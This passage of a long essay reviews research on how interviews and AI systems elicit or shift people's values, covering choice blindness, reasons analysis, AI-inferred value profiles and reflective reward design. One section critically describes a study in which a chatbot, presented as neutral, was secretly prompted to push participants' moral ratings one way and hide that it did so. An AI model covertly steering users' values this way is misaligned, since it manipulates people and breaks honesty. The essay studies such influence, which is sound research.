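None of these studies altered a value during a full interview. An investigator could do this with 400 people and a value on which they are likely to differ, such as whether to give someone all of the bad news or leave out anything that would only frighten them. Half of the participants would rate a dozen short statements, including one about this value. The other half would answer interview questions about their own lives until they accepted a card that stated a position on it. Later in the session, the investigator would show everyone their answer again, reversed for a random half of each group, and ask whether it was right.

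If the interviewed participants caught nearly all the reversals and the others caught half, choice blindness would mostly be a problem with quick ratings. If both groups caught half, a card that someone had discussed for fifteen minutes would be as vulnerable to choice blindness as a rating on a scale.

This design still depends on a false record, so the investigator should interview another 100 people without one. The interviewer would offer them the reversed wording during the conversation, as a first attempt at a restatement, and then continue as usual, which is how real mistakes happen. If these people rejected the reversed wording much more often than those who saw it on a card they had already approved, the card group's trust in their own record would explain much of the difference.

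To find out whether arguing for a wrong value makes people more likely to keep it, the investigator would ask a random half of those who saw a reversed wording to explain it. A week later, another interviewer, who didn't know which wording anyone had seen, would ask all of them for advice on new cases, such as a friend waiting for the results of a worrying scan. The comparison should include the people who rejected the wording, to avoid repeating the weakness of the 2018 study.

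The investigator would have to keep the trick secret until then, so some participants might spend a week with a false idea of what they value. An ethics committee could reasonably insist on a shorter wait.

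## Whether examining a value changes it

The Swedish participants changed their opinions after researchers showed them false records of their answers. An honest interview might also change what people value, simply by making them examine something they usually don't. By the end of her interview, Maya wanted someone who knows the father to stay close to him. She may have valued that for years without having words for it, or she may have come to value it during the conversation because a question happened to make her think of her grandmother, and she would accept the final wording in either case.

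### Choosing a poster after explaining one's taste

Timothy Wilson, one of the psychologists behind the stockings experiment, suspected that people who look for reasons can talk themselves out of what they like. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues tested this with 43 women at the University of Virginia. Each woman looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree and career plans. After all the women had rated the posters, the experimenter told each woman she could take one home, and left the room while she chose.

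Of the 21 women who had written about careers, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned 40 of the women and asked whether they still had their poster, whether it was on the wall, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a combined score with a mean of zero, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others averaged 0.26.

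On the day, the women who gave reasons had rated the posters they went on to choose at least as highly as the other group had rated theirs. If an interviewer had asked them that afternoon whether they had picked the poster they liked best, they would have sincerely said yes.

Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons give ones that are easy to put into words. Most of us can explain why a cat on a rope is funny but not why a Monet is beautiful. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, but for the art posters the two numbers were closer. Their ratings then followed the reasons they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. Once the posters were at home, the women presumably stopped listing reasons and went back to judging pictures as they usually did.

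An earlier study by Wilson and Schooler, *Thinking too much* (1991), found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jams. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard, because someone who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. The standard in the poster study was how the women themselves later felt about their choices, which is much closer to what an interviewer needs to know.

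The explanation is less certain than the result. Women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than women in the other group who took one (−0.10 against 0.23). They should have been content if the problem was that giving reasons led some women to take the wrong poster. These smaller groups are hard to compare, because the women sorted themselves into them by choosing, and the follow-up reached only six who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster. The researchers also inferred each woman's original taste from the other group's instead of measuring it beforehand.

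Giving reasons seems to change people's attitudes less when they know the subject well. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters at 5.56 out of 9, compared with 7.39 for those who didn't. Among women who had taken more courses, the figures were 6.50 and 6.25. With data on courses from only 35 women, the difference between these two patterns was only suggestive (p = 0.10), but Wilson and two colleagues had found something similar with political opinions in 1989. People who know a subject tend to have beliefs about it that support the same attitude, so it matters less which ones come to mind.

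If the same is true of values, it helps to ask about something the person has lived through. Maya knows what a full house was like for her grandmother. Someone who has never dealt with dementia might say whatever comes easily about care homes, such as that they are safe or expensive. On that view, it is safer for the values-card chatbot to ask for personal stories than to ask about role models.

Wilson and colleagues did not condemn all introspection. They cite studies in which people who concentrated on their feelings, without trying to explain them, kept their attitudes. Asking Maya what her grandmother's last year was like may therefore change her view less than asking why she holds it. Their participants spent only a short time on their reasons, and a longer analysis might have better results. Repetition alone doesn't seem to help, since people in another of Wilson's studies changed their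 attitudes about as much after four rounds of giving reasons as after one.

### Values with few reasons behind them

Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that people mostly haven't thought about why they hold their values, even though they take them seriously. A truism is a belief that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. Someone who has never had to defend helpfulness may have no defence ready.

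In the Opinion Science podcast interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio describes what happens when researchers ask people why they value helping. People say that helping is important because we should help others, or because their family taught them so. Some eventually suggest that others may help them in return, and then wonder which comes first.

In the first of Maio and Olson's three experiments, people analysed their reasons for particular values, and their ratings of those values changed. In the second, the researchers gave some participants supporting arguments, and only people without those arguments changed their ratings. Frost (2006), in *The Use of Social Values*, a doctoral thesis that Maio supervised, explains that participants received the arguments before they considered their own reasons, and that the ratings were of how important the values were. If giving reasons were enough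 to change the ratings, the arguments should have made no difference, so the likelier cause is that people looked for reasons and found few.

In the third experiment, Maio and Olson found the same effect across people who differed in a range of personal characteristics. After the analysis, the ratings predicted attitudes on related subjects less well among high self-monitors, who change how they present themselves to suit the company they are in. Maio and Olson found no such loss among the other participants. These participants' new ratings apparently fitted their other attitudes about as well as the old ones had, which would be surprising if the exercise had only confused them.

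Later work by the same psychologists supports this. Frost cites evidence from 2003 that both personal and societal values behave like truisms. In *The vulnerability of values to attack* (2003), Bernard, Maio and Olson found that people who first built up support for equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it. Maio recalls in the podcast that a two-page attack on equality shifted people's ratings by roughly 30 to 50%, which surprised him, though he was speaking from memory and nobody followed those people up. Maio worked on all of this research, so a replication by a group with no stake in the idea would add more than another by his own group.

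A value can matter a great deal to someone who can't argue for it. Frost reports that Maio and Olson suggest its importance comes from strong feelings about it and memories of acting on it. Maio says in the podcast that how important people rated a value was closely related to their feelings about it but had little connection with their reasons for it. This is another reason to ask Owen about his brother's boiler before asking him why honesty matters.

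But a good interview also supplies what Maio and Olson's participants lacked. Maya leaves hers with a story, a reason and a sentence that connects them, so she may hold the value more firmly than before.

Thinking about reasons can also bring people's conduct closer to their values. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (2001) found that participants who thought about their reasons for valuing equality then treated members of arbitrary groups more equally than participants who were only reminded of the value. The results for helpfulness were similar. But in earlier studies by Wilson's group, the attitudes people expressed after analysing their reasons predicted their later behaviour poorly. The difference may depend on which reasons people find. People may act on a value more readily when most of those reasons support it, and move away from their usual preferences when the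 reasons favour something else, as with the cat posters.

### A chatbot with a direction

In these studies people examined their views more or less alone. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong examined theirs with a chatbot that was secretly set up to change their minds. They read eight short scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In random order, four of the conversations were about the scenario and four were small talk, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, as a control.

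The prompt described the chatbot as a coach with a "neutral position". It was to restate the event in one sentence, ask the participant to sum it up in their own words, and ask for the reasons behind the rating. It was then to offer a comparison and a few further considerations, summarise where they agreed and differed, and ask an open question. The considerations all favoured one side. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the person or harm that could still be put right. If it was below 5, the chatbot emphasised points such as foreseeable harm and better alternatives that the person had ignored. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a side at random. The prompt told it not to reveal which side it favoured.

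Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the scenarios again 14 to 16 days later. The table gives their average ratings. Only 26 of them had first rated at least one scenario low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view.

| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
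| Small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report large effect sizes, from 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversation and up to 2.27 at the follow-up (2.07 in their abstract). Dividing the average change by the ordinary spread of the ratings, a common way to calculate effect size, gives values that are still large for a five-minute conversation: about 0.95 for the stricter direction and 0.45 to 0.7 for the lenient one.

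Whether the change lasted is less clear. Someone who rates a middling scenario an 8 will tend to rate it lower next time, and someone who rates it a 2 will tend to rate it higher, whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean, and the chatbot nearly always pushed people in the direction they would have drifted anyway. To allow for this, the researchers divided the small-talk scenarios into those with high and low first ratings. Neither set moved during the session, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, the high small-talk ratings also fell.

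The researchers note that the lenient ratings held steady over those two weeks and conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the small-talk ratings fell over the same period, the gap between the two shrank. The paper doesn't report the more direct comparison, between the first rating and the last, with the small-talk scenarios divided in the same way. Its claim that the effect grew stronger over time therefore rests on weak evidence.

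Because the control condition was small talk, the experiment also can't distinguish the effect of steering from the effect of discussing a scenario at all. Considering both sides of a question might by itself pull extreme ratings towards the middle, which is where the chatbot was steering them. A third condition, in which an even-handed chatbot discussed the same scenarios, would have separated the two effects, and it would have been the condition most like a value interview.

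Teng and colleagues say participants remained unaware of the influence, but don't report asking them about it. They inferred this because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. A person can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps making excuses for the teacher with the ruler. Some of Wu's participants had noticed the switched replies but didn't report them.

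The title also claims more than the experiment measured. Participants judged eight scenarios that the researchers had picked because people in a pilot study rated them as moderately immoral. The pilot participants' average confidence in their ratings was between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. In one scenario, a judge takes a case in which a friend is the defendant. A participant might become more lenient because the chatbot suggested that the judge had no alternative, which would change what the participant assumes about the case but not how much they value impartiality. Participants' views on how severely to punish people changed much less consistently, and the overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks.

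### Influence without a target

The Hong Kong chatbot had the participant's rating and selected considerations to shift it. A value interviewer is very different, with no instruction to move people in a set direction. But an interviewer can still influence people unintentionally when restating what they say, asking for reasons, suggesting comparisons or summing up.

The choice of example may matter most. Frost's experiments suggest that abstract values affect behaviour in a particular situation indirectly, through concrete instances of those values. Maya's interviewer asked whether she had ever faced anything like the care-home decision, and she recalled her grandmother. Another interviewer might have asked whether anyone had ever overruled her on something that was hers to decide. She might then have remembered her parents choosing her school, and accepted a card about letting people keep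 control of their own lives. Both cards could be true of her, and the two questions would have drawn her attention to different values she already held.

Follow-up questions have a similar effect. When Maya mentions a house full of relatives, the interviewer can ask who sat with her grandmother or how tired her mother was. Asking about her mother leads towards a value about carers. The interviewer then has to put Maya's answers into words, and some values, like some reasons for choosing a poster, are easier to put into words than others.

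If many human interviewers made such choices haphazardly, their influence might roughly cancel out over a large group, although each person's card would still reflect their own interviewer's choices. A single chatbot interviewing everyone could bias every interview in the same direction.

### Distortion or learning

Suppose that before the interview Maya would have told any daughter to keep her father at home, and afterwards she says that it depends on where somebody will know him. She stands behind the new view. On one reading, the interview distorted her values by giving the memory of her grandmother more weight than she normally gives it. On the other, she learned that someone can be alone in a house full of people, and she now considers this whenever the question comes up.

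The second reading is more than a generous description of the first. People often talk a decision through with friends because they hope to see it differently afterwards. Baron and Leshner, who studied values that people call absolute, note that people may want public decisions to follow the values they hold on reflection, even if they don't live up to those values themselves. Someone who feels that way wouldn't want an interviewer to record only what they thought before reflecting. Whether a value's history affects its authority is a philosophical question, but experiments can help show which kind of change took place.

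The easiest thing to check is whether a change lasts. Satisfaction with the posters fell within weeks, which suggests that the reasons persuaded people only temporarily. But false feedback about political opinions still had an effect after a week, and that effect was not learning. A change that fades is therefore better evidence of distortion than a lasting change is of learning, though fading is still ambiguous because people forget good points as well as bad ones. An investigator could remind them of the point and see whether it still convinces them.

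Comparing differently framed interviews is more informative. An investigator could ask 300 people to choose between two cards for the care-home case, one about someone who knows the father staying close and one about his own wishes deciding. Assume that half choose the first card. The investigator then assigns them at random to an interview that starts from a story about loneliness, an interview that starts from a story about being overruled, or no interview, and afterwards asks everyone to choose again. Here are two invented results, showing how many people in each group of 100 now choose the card about staying close:

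| | Started from loneliness | Started from being overruled | No interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 71 | 68 | 51 |
| Second result | 75 | 28 | 51 |

In the first result, the interviews changed people's choices, and where the interviews began made little difference. This would be expected if people had noticed something relevant to the case, but it could also happen if both interviewers preferred the same card. In the second result, people's choices followed the opening story. An investigator who combined the two kinds of interview would find that 52% chose the first card, almost the same as without an interview, and might conclude that interviews have no effect.

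Teng and colleagues didn't compare participants who gave the same first rating but heard opposite sides, because the first rating determined which side the chatbot argued. If they had assigned the side at random, and people who began with a 7 had moved up or down to match it, that would have been much stronger evidence that the considerations mattered less than who selected them.

The third kind of evidence comes from telling people how the influence worked and asking whether they still agree. Someone in Hong Kong might reread the transcript and say that the chatbot was biased but right about the pressure on the teacher. Someone else might feel cheated and return to their first rating. The paper reports no ratings made after such a disclosure.

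People who are told about an influence may keep the resulting view because the influence still works on them. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them that the assistants were biased. Other people may reject a good argument because they resent how it reached them. To estimate how common such rejection is, the investigator could openly give another group the same considerations, as one side of an argument, and compare how many people in each group accept them.

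An interviewer could do a modest version of this without an experiment. After Maya accepts her card, the interviewer could explain that the question about her own experience was only one way to approach the subject, and ask about a time when someone overruled her. If she finds a second value, the interviewer could ask her to compare the two in the night-shift case, where the father would rather stay at home but nobody would be awake to keep him company. She might keep her card, change it or decide she isn't sure. This would take ten more minutes and show whether her first "yes" had depended on hearing only one of the questions.

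## Values an AI inferred from a month of chats

Maya's interviewer asked questions to find a value, and each question could have steered her. Bhada Yun, Renn Su and April Yi Wang tried a method that doesn't ask people about their values directly. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted with a bot about their daily lives for about a month, and AI models inferred their values from what they had written. The participants then spent up to two hours judging the results. Unlike people making values cards, they didn't edit anything to make it fit, and some of what they judged was deliberately wrong.

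The researchers recruited participants through their own personal and professional networks. Participants were between 20 and 29 and averaged 23, and many were moving country or starting a degree or career. They named 15 cultural identities, among them Mongolian, Korean and Danish, and each received about $84. They had to chat at least eight times for five minutes or more, and on average they sent 159 messages over 3.3 hours. The time between the first and last chat ranged from 7 to 52 days, so "a month" is only approximate, and six people finished within two weeks.

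The bot, Day, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to act like a good friend, claim to have a body and complain if the conversation got boring. They didn't mention finding out anyone's values, which Yun and colleagues say let values emerge naturally. But before each session another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the participant's earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day to follow. One of the two prompts for these strategies covered the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The strategies may therefore have steered some chats towards values, although participants had no reason to see the chats as interviews.

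For comparison, participants filled in a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has 57 short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to her to be wealthy", which people rate from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three descriptions go with each of 19 values, including achievement, tradition and the security of one's country. To see which values each person ranked above others, the researchers subtracted the person's average rating across all 57 descriptions from their score for each value. This suits Forer's point that people differ mainly in the relative strength of their traits.

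### Rating four personas

Participants read AI-written answers to five questions. Two were the same for everyone, one about wealth and what the wealthy owe society and the other about whether a thriving society needs strong communities or individual freedom more. The other three were ones each participant had said they would use to decide whether someone could be a friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

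Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, wrote four answers to every question, each in the voice of a different persona. Participants rated how much each answer was like them on a scale from 1 to 6, without knowing which persona it came from.

| Persona | What the model worked from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-based | A profile and memories from the chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
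| Survey-based | The participant's scores on the 19 values | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random | Random scores on the 19 values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite | The chat profile, with instructions to contradict it | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

Yun and colleagues convert an average rating m into a percentage with the formula (m − 1) / 5 × 100, so a rating of 1 becomes 0% and a rating of 6 becomes 100%. The chat-based persona's 77% therefore means that participants gave its answers an average rating of about 4.9, where 5 stands for "like me", not that they accepted 77% of the answers.

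The random persona's 51% corresponds to an average of about 3.5, and a 3 already means "a little like me", so an answer based on nothing about the participant got halfway up the scale. Some participants said they gave it middling scores because it was nice, or general enough to "encompass any kind of value", which is how the astrology-book statements worked on Forer's students. The chat-based persona's 77% is therefore less impressive than it looks, since it covers only about half the distance between the random persona's score and a perfect one.

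A decoy persona based on another participant's questionnaire would have been fairer than one based on random scores, and it would probably have scored higher still. Random scores can combine values in ways that few real people do. Most people care more about those close to them than about having power over others, and more people would have seen themselves in a persona with these common priorities.

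The opposite persona was a weaker decoy, partly because participants could recognize it by its style. In one example in the paper, the other three personas answer the question about community in a chatty voice, while the opposite persona begins by saying it "would posit" something about individual liberty. A participant could reject that answer for its style without considering what it said about liberty. Even so, the opposite persona averaged 3.10 on this question.

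Style is a problem for the other comparisons too. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings combine what a persona believes with how it talks, because people in their pilot tests judged the two together. The model could draw on the participant's way of writing only when it wrote as the chat-based persona. One participant recognised "the exact words" she used, and another noticed mentions of national parks and her fear of heights. The chat-based persona's four-point lead over the survey-based one could easily come from details like these, or from chance.

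The survey-based and random personas make a cleaner comparison. The same model wrote both from 19 numbers, with no personal details, so the 22-point difference should come mostly from the values. This is good evidence that participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read. But they had reported the values they recognised in the survey, so the comparison doesn't show that an AI can find people's values in their chats.

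### The survey's chart and the AI's chart

To test that more directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only the chats. The researchers turned its answers and the participant's own into radar charts, with a spoke for each value. In each of three rounds, participants saw two unlabelled charts and chose the one that represented them better. They compared their survey chart with its mirror image, then the AI's chart with its mirror image, and finally the survey chart with the AI's. In a mirror image, a value two points above the person's average became two points below it.

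In the last round, 15 participants chose the chart from their own survey and 5 chose the AI's. If they had all been guessing, a split at least this uneven would have happened about 4% of the time, so they probably could tell the difference. Because the sample was so small, the share who would prefer the AI's chart could be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly a half, even among similar people. P13, who chose the survey chart, also called the AI's chart "even better than the one based on my survey".

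The paper doesn't report how many people rejected the mirror images, which would show whether participants could read the charts. If 19 of the 20 rejected both mirror images, the five who preferred the AI's chart probably recognized something in it. If only 14 did, some of the five may have been unable to read a chart with 19 spokes. Carlson had the same worry about his graphs with 18 scales.

Comparing the individual answers doesn't depend on anyone's ability to read a chart. The AI gave the same rating as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For the scores on whole values, the rank correlation was about 0.58, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Yun and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

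But two people choosing ratings at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. And when nearly everyone rates a value highly, an AI can get close to each person's rating without knowing anything about them. For the value of forming one's own ideas, 74.6% of the AI's ratings were within one point. Yet its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for what chance would produce, was 0.01. The AI was close to right about most people and had almost no idea who valued independent thought more than others did. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and it averages about 0.25 across the 19 values. (The percentages for single values fit 63 answers, or three each from 21 people, so an extra set of answers may have slipped into the analysis.)

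The AI also tended to rate self-direction too high, and tradition and power too low. The researchers suspect that the model's training data made it favour autonomy. Gaps in the chats could have added to the errors, since few people bring up their family's customs or the defence of their country when chatting with a bot about their day. P7, a participant, said that anyone who only heard about her job would base their impression of her on it.

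### P6 and the security of his country

After the researchers revealed which chart was which, participants could read the AI's reasons for all 57 ratings. P6, a Chinese PhD student in educational technology, was one of the 15 who had preferred their own survey chart. He had given a 5 to the statement that it is important for his country to be secure and stable, and the AI had given it a 2. The subject had never come up in his chats. The AI explained, in the first person as if P6 were speaking, that this was "not really something I think about". P6 read it and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

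The AI may have corrected him. A secure country sounds like a good thing, so people can easily give it a 5 without asking whether it matters to anything they do. Values cards define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing, and by that definition something P6 never thinks about can't be one of his values. P6 thought that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better. He also said that his chats had revealed a wish to be rich, which he had been talking himself out of when he chose to do a PhD.

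Yun and colleagues think it more likely that P6 deferred to a fluent explanation, which they call an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. P6 confirmed only that he doesn't think about national security, and he may still value it. Someone who has always lived in a stable country may rarely think about its stability but care about it a great deal when it breaks down. Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people across many situations, and a goal can matter to someone even when nothing threatens it.

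His silence was also very weak evidence. P6 sent 70 messages, the fewest of any participant. Suppose that 90% of people who value national security would never mention it in eight casual chats, and 97% of those who don't value it wouldn't either. An investigator who had thought it 60% likely that P6 valued it should then have lowered that estimate only to 58%. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result, because hardly anyone brings the subject up.

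Other participants rejected explanations that were just as fluent. P1 had rated being wealthy a 5, and he laughed when the AI justified its rating of 2 partly by noting that he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. P10 had rated the importance of never being shamed a 3. The AI rated it a 6, with a stated confidence of 95%, because she had written that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. She answered that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. P19 enjoyed provoking Day to see how it would react, but he did not accept this as a sign that he wanted power over people.

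In each of these cases the AI relied on something the participant had said, so the participant could explain what they had meant. P6 had never mentioned national security, so he had no remark to reinterpret. He couldn't deny the omission, which may have made the conclusion harder to resist. He also rated answers fairly generously. On one of the five persona questions, he gave a 6 to both the chat-based answer and the opposite one, and said they didn't contradict each other.

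P9's response to a similar discrepancy was more informative. She had rated caring for nature a 5, and the AI had rated it a 2. "I do care for nature a lot," she said, "but I'm not doing much to contribute to the cause." She accepted that the lower rating was reasonable given her behaviour, but still considered nature important to her. P6 could have drawn the same distinction between caring and acting, and an interviewer could have helped by asking how he would feel if his country became less stable.

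An experiment could separate correction from deference more reliably. A model would write equally fluent reasons for a 2 and for a 5 from the same person's chats, and each participant would read one set, chosen at random. Reasons for a 5 aren't hard to find. On this same statement, the AI gave P3 a 5 because he liked strategy games, read about the risks of AI and wanted to go to law school. P3 had also given himself a 5, and he found the explanation strikingly precise. If people like P6 moved towards whichever rating they had read reasons for, their agreement would show very little about which rating was right.

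*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a related design to study advice from AI. It pairs each of two recommendations with each of two justifications based on different values, so the researchers can separate people's responses to the recommendation from their responses to the reasons. Human annotators who hadn't seen the intended labels also identified which value each justification appealed to. A similar check on the four personas would have shown whether an outsider thought the opposite persona opposed the participant's values or just sounded pompous.

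### Participants who had misread the survey

Participants can check some changes of mind themselves, without an experiment. P2 was one of the five who preferred the AI's chart. When she compared the AI's answers about leadership with her own, she realised that she had misunderstood statements the AI had understood. "Probably it's my fault," she said, "I read badly some questions." P17 found that he had misunderstood some statements too.

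The AI's answers drew P2's attention to the mistake, but she could check it herself by rereading the statements. Anyone else could also check whether they meant what she had first thought. P6 changed his mind about himself and had no text to check this against. As far as the paper shows, he hadn't misread anything.

Misreadings like P2's also make the questionnaire an unreliable standard for judging the AI, because when the two disagree, the person's own answer may be the wrong one. P5 said that Koreans tend to choose middle answers, and that she might answer in a more opinionated way, as the AI had, if she took the survey again. Subtracting a person's average rating corrects for people who rate everything highly, but not for people who avoid both ends of the scale.

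Sometimes the right reading was unclear. P16 found P6's statement about a "secure and stable" country hard to answer because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. P2 asked the researcher what power over resources meant and, after hearing the explanation, said she would have answered as the AI did. The researcher's explanation changed her answer, which then happened to match the AI's rating.

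### Feeling understood and being understood

Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived alignment, whether people feel that an AI understands their values, from actual alignment, whether it does. They warn that a persuasive explanation can sway people's judgements, and that nothing the participants said verifies the AI's account of them. Of the 20 participants, 18 agreed that a graph of topics from their chats accurately represented their values, and by the end 13 agreed that AI can understand human values. Both findings are about perceived alignment. The graph's acceptance rate is similar to those for values cards and has the same weakness, because nobody saw a graph made from someone else's chats.

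The paper doesn't always keep to its own distinction. It says the AI sometimes captured people's "actual" stance better than their own answers did, and it concludes that AI can hold up a mirror that is "sometimes clearer than our own self-perception". The evidence for this is mostly what participants said after reading the AI's reasons, and elsewhere the researchers treat some of the same reactions as possible automation bias. They didn't observe how anyone behaved outside the chats and the interview, so they couldn't independently tell whether P6's first rating or his second thoughts described him better.

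Twenty people are enough to show that something can happen. One person gave up his own rating after reading an AI's reasons, which is worth knowing even if it is rare. A sample this small can also detect a large difference, such as the one between the chat-based and random personas, but it is likely to miss a small one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports needing roughly 75 to 100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 20 people, the effect would have to be more than twice as large for the same chance of detection.

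The study also can't show how often people defer as P6 did. Yun and colleagues say that several others noticed the same pull but don't say how many, and a count from this group might not apply to anyone else. People in their early twenties who are changing country or career may be less settled in their values than a 50-year-old, and quicker to accept a new description of themselves. They may also be more used to chatbots and better at spotting when one is wrong.

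Measuring how often people defer would take hundreds of participants with their own chats, and explanations assigned at random. A larger sample wouldn't be enough by itself. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) collected answers from 601 people about how well an AI's values seemed to match theirs, but they judged prepared scenarios, such as an autonomous car and a medical care robot, and none had to decide whether an AI was right about them.

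People can also think that an AI has described them correctly and still not want anyone to use the description. The profiles came from chats with Day, and no one approved any of the values during the process. P16 said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. Of the 20 participants, 18 agreed that the graph represented their values accurately and 17 were worried about companies using this technology to create value profiles, so at least 15 must have held both views.

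## Checking elicited values against choices

P6 gave two opinions about whether national security mattered to him, and neither opinion could show which was right. Investigators can avoid relying on such opinions by using an elicited value to predict choices that played no part in eliciting it. For example, Maya's card should help someone guess how she would answer a new question about a hospital or a boarding school. Accurate guesses would support the motivation claim, whatever she thinks of the card's wording.

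### Predicting judgements from a reflective dialogue

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether reflection helps a language model predict a person's judgements. Of the 30 people they recruited at the University of Waterloo, 21 judged whether a character in a simple computer game behaved respectfully, and nine judged whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either could harm someone.

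In the game, four characters each own an orchard on a small grid scattered with apples and rubbish. The blue character earns points for picking apples but not for clearing rubbish. Participants had very different ideas of respect. One considered only whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven criteria each.

The dialogue went as follows:

1. The software picked a few varied examples of the character's behaviour, and the participant said whether each was respectful and why.

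2. A language model, GPT-3.5, suggested which features the participant seemed to be going by and mentioned others they could consider.

3. The participant explained which of these mattered to them. If this changed their idea of respect, they went over the examples once more. Seven of the 21 did so, and one of the nine in the car study.

4. The software found the new example that the model was least sure about, where it gave "respectful" and "disrespectful" the most similar probabilities. The participant judged and explained that one too.

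5. The model read the whole conversation and judged further examples as it expected this participant to.

When the model suggests which features a participant is going by, it offers a restatement that the participant can correct. The exchange took 16 minutes on average in the game study. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the predictions on 20 of them. A version without reflection used examples picked the same way and included participants' explanations, but the model made no suggestions. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, without any text.

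| What the prediction used | Respect in the game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from every participant, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The game figures average the success rates for respectful and disrespectful examples, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points in the game study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points in the car study (4 to 27, based on only nine people).

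The gain in accuracy is evidence that a reflective conversation helps predict later judgements, but it is less clear why. Participants told the model more when they answered its suggestions, and the gain might have been as large if they had spent the same time explaining extra examples. The dialogue may also have changed the judgements the model was predicting. In interviews afterwards, several participants said the model's alternatives had led them to revise their idea of respect, and they had labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. If the version without reflection used explanations from before the revision, it was predicting judgements from views that participants had since changed. Having people label some scenarios before the dialogue would show how much of the gain came from these changes.

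The car study favours preference capture. A network trained on 30 of a person's own choices did much better than the dialogue, and so did one trained on all nine people's choices without regard to who was answering. In the game study, where people agreed less, the dialogue did better with only four examples than training on 30 labels did. Blair and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when people disagree and examples are scarce. A more recent model than GPT-3.5 might also learn more from the same conversations.

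Putting values into words loses some information. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes a system that turns a person's example ratings into a written description of their values, then uses it to predict their other ratings. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the examples and predicted better than demographic details. The examples themselves predicted best, but a person can read a description and object to it, which is hard to do with a list of ratings.

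### Ten questions after a game about scams

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, drew out people's values without asking for them directly. A researcher led ten people aged 21 to 66 through a story about online scams, in which they played themselves. In one scene, an elderly concierge asked for help setting up an email account, and the players had to decide whether to spend time helping him. They kept diaries during the game and afterwards compared the game with their own lives. ChatGPT-4o then wrote a moral profile of each player from these records.

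A few days later the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get half off their next purchase. The model correctly predicted 81% of the answers from the profiles when it had background material on anthropology and instructions to interpret the records as an anthropologist would. It predicted 68% with only the players' records and a description of the game, and 51% with the records alone.

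With ten people and ten questions each, 81% is about 81 correct answers, 13 more than the version without the anthropology got. The paper doesn't report a score for a simple rule, such as always guessing "no". All the questions were about digital privacy, and people who have just played a game about scams may turn down most offers that ask for their data. If they refused 75% of the time, that rule would score 75%. The players never approved their profiles, so the result shows that a profile can predict answers without anyone endorsing it.

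### Answers about life and choices about money

A questionnaire records what people say they would do. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, also measured choices with money at stake. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their life stories and views on society. A language model then read each transcript and imitated the person interviewed.

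The imitations matched 69.4% of people's answers on the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire about Americans' opinions. Adding other survey answers to the transcripts raised this to 72.8%. Guessing the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3%.

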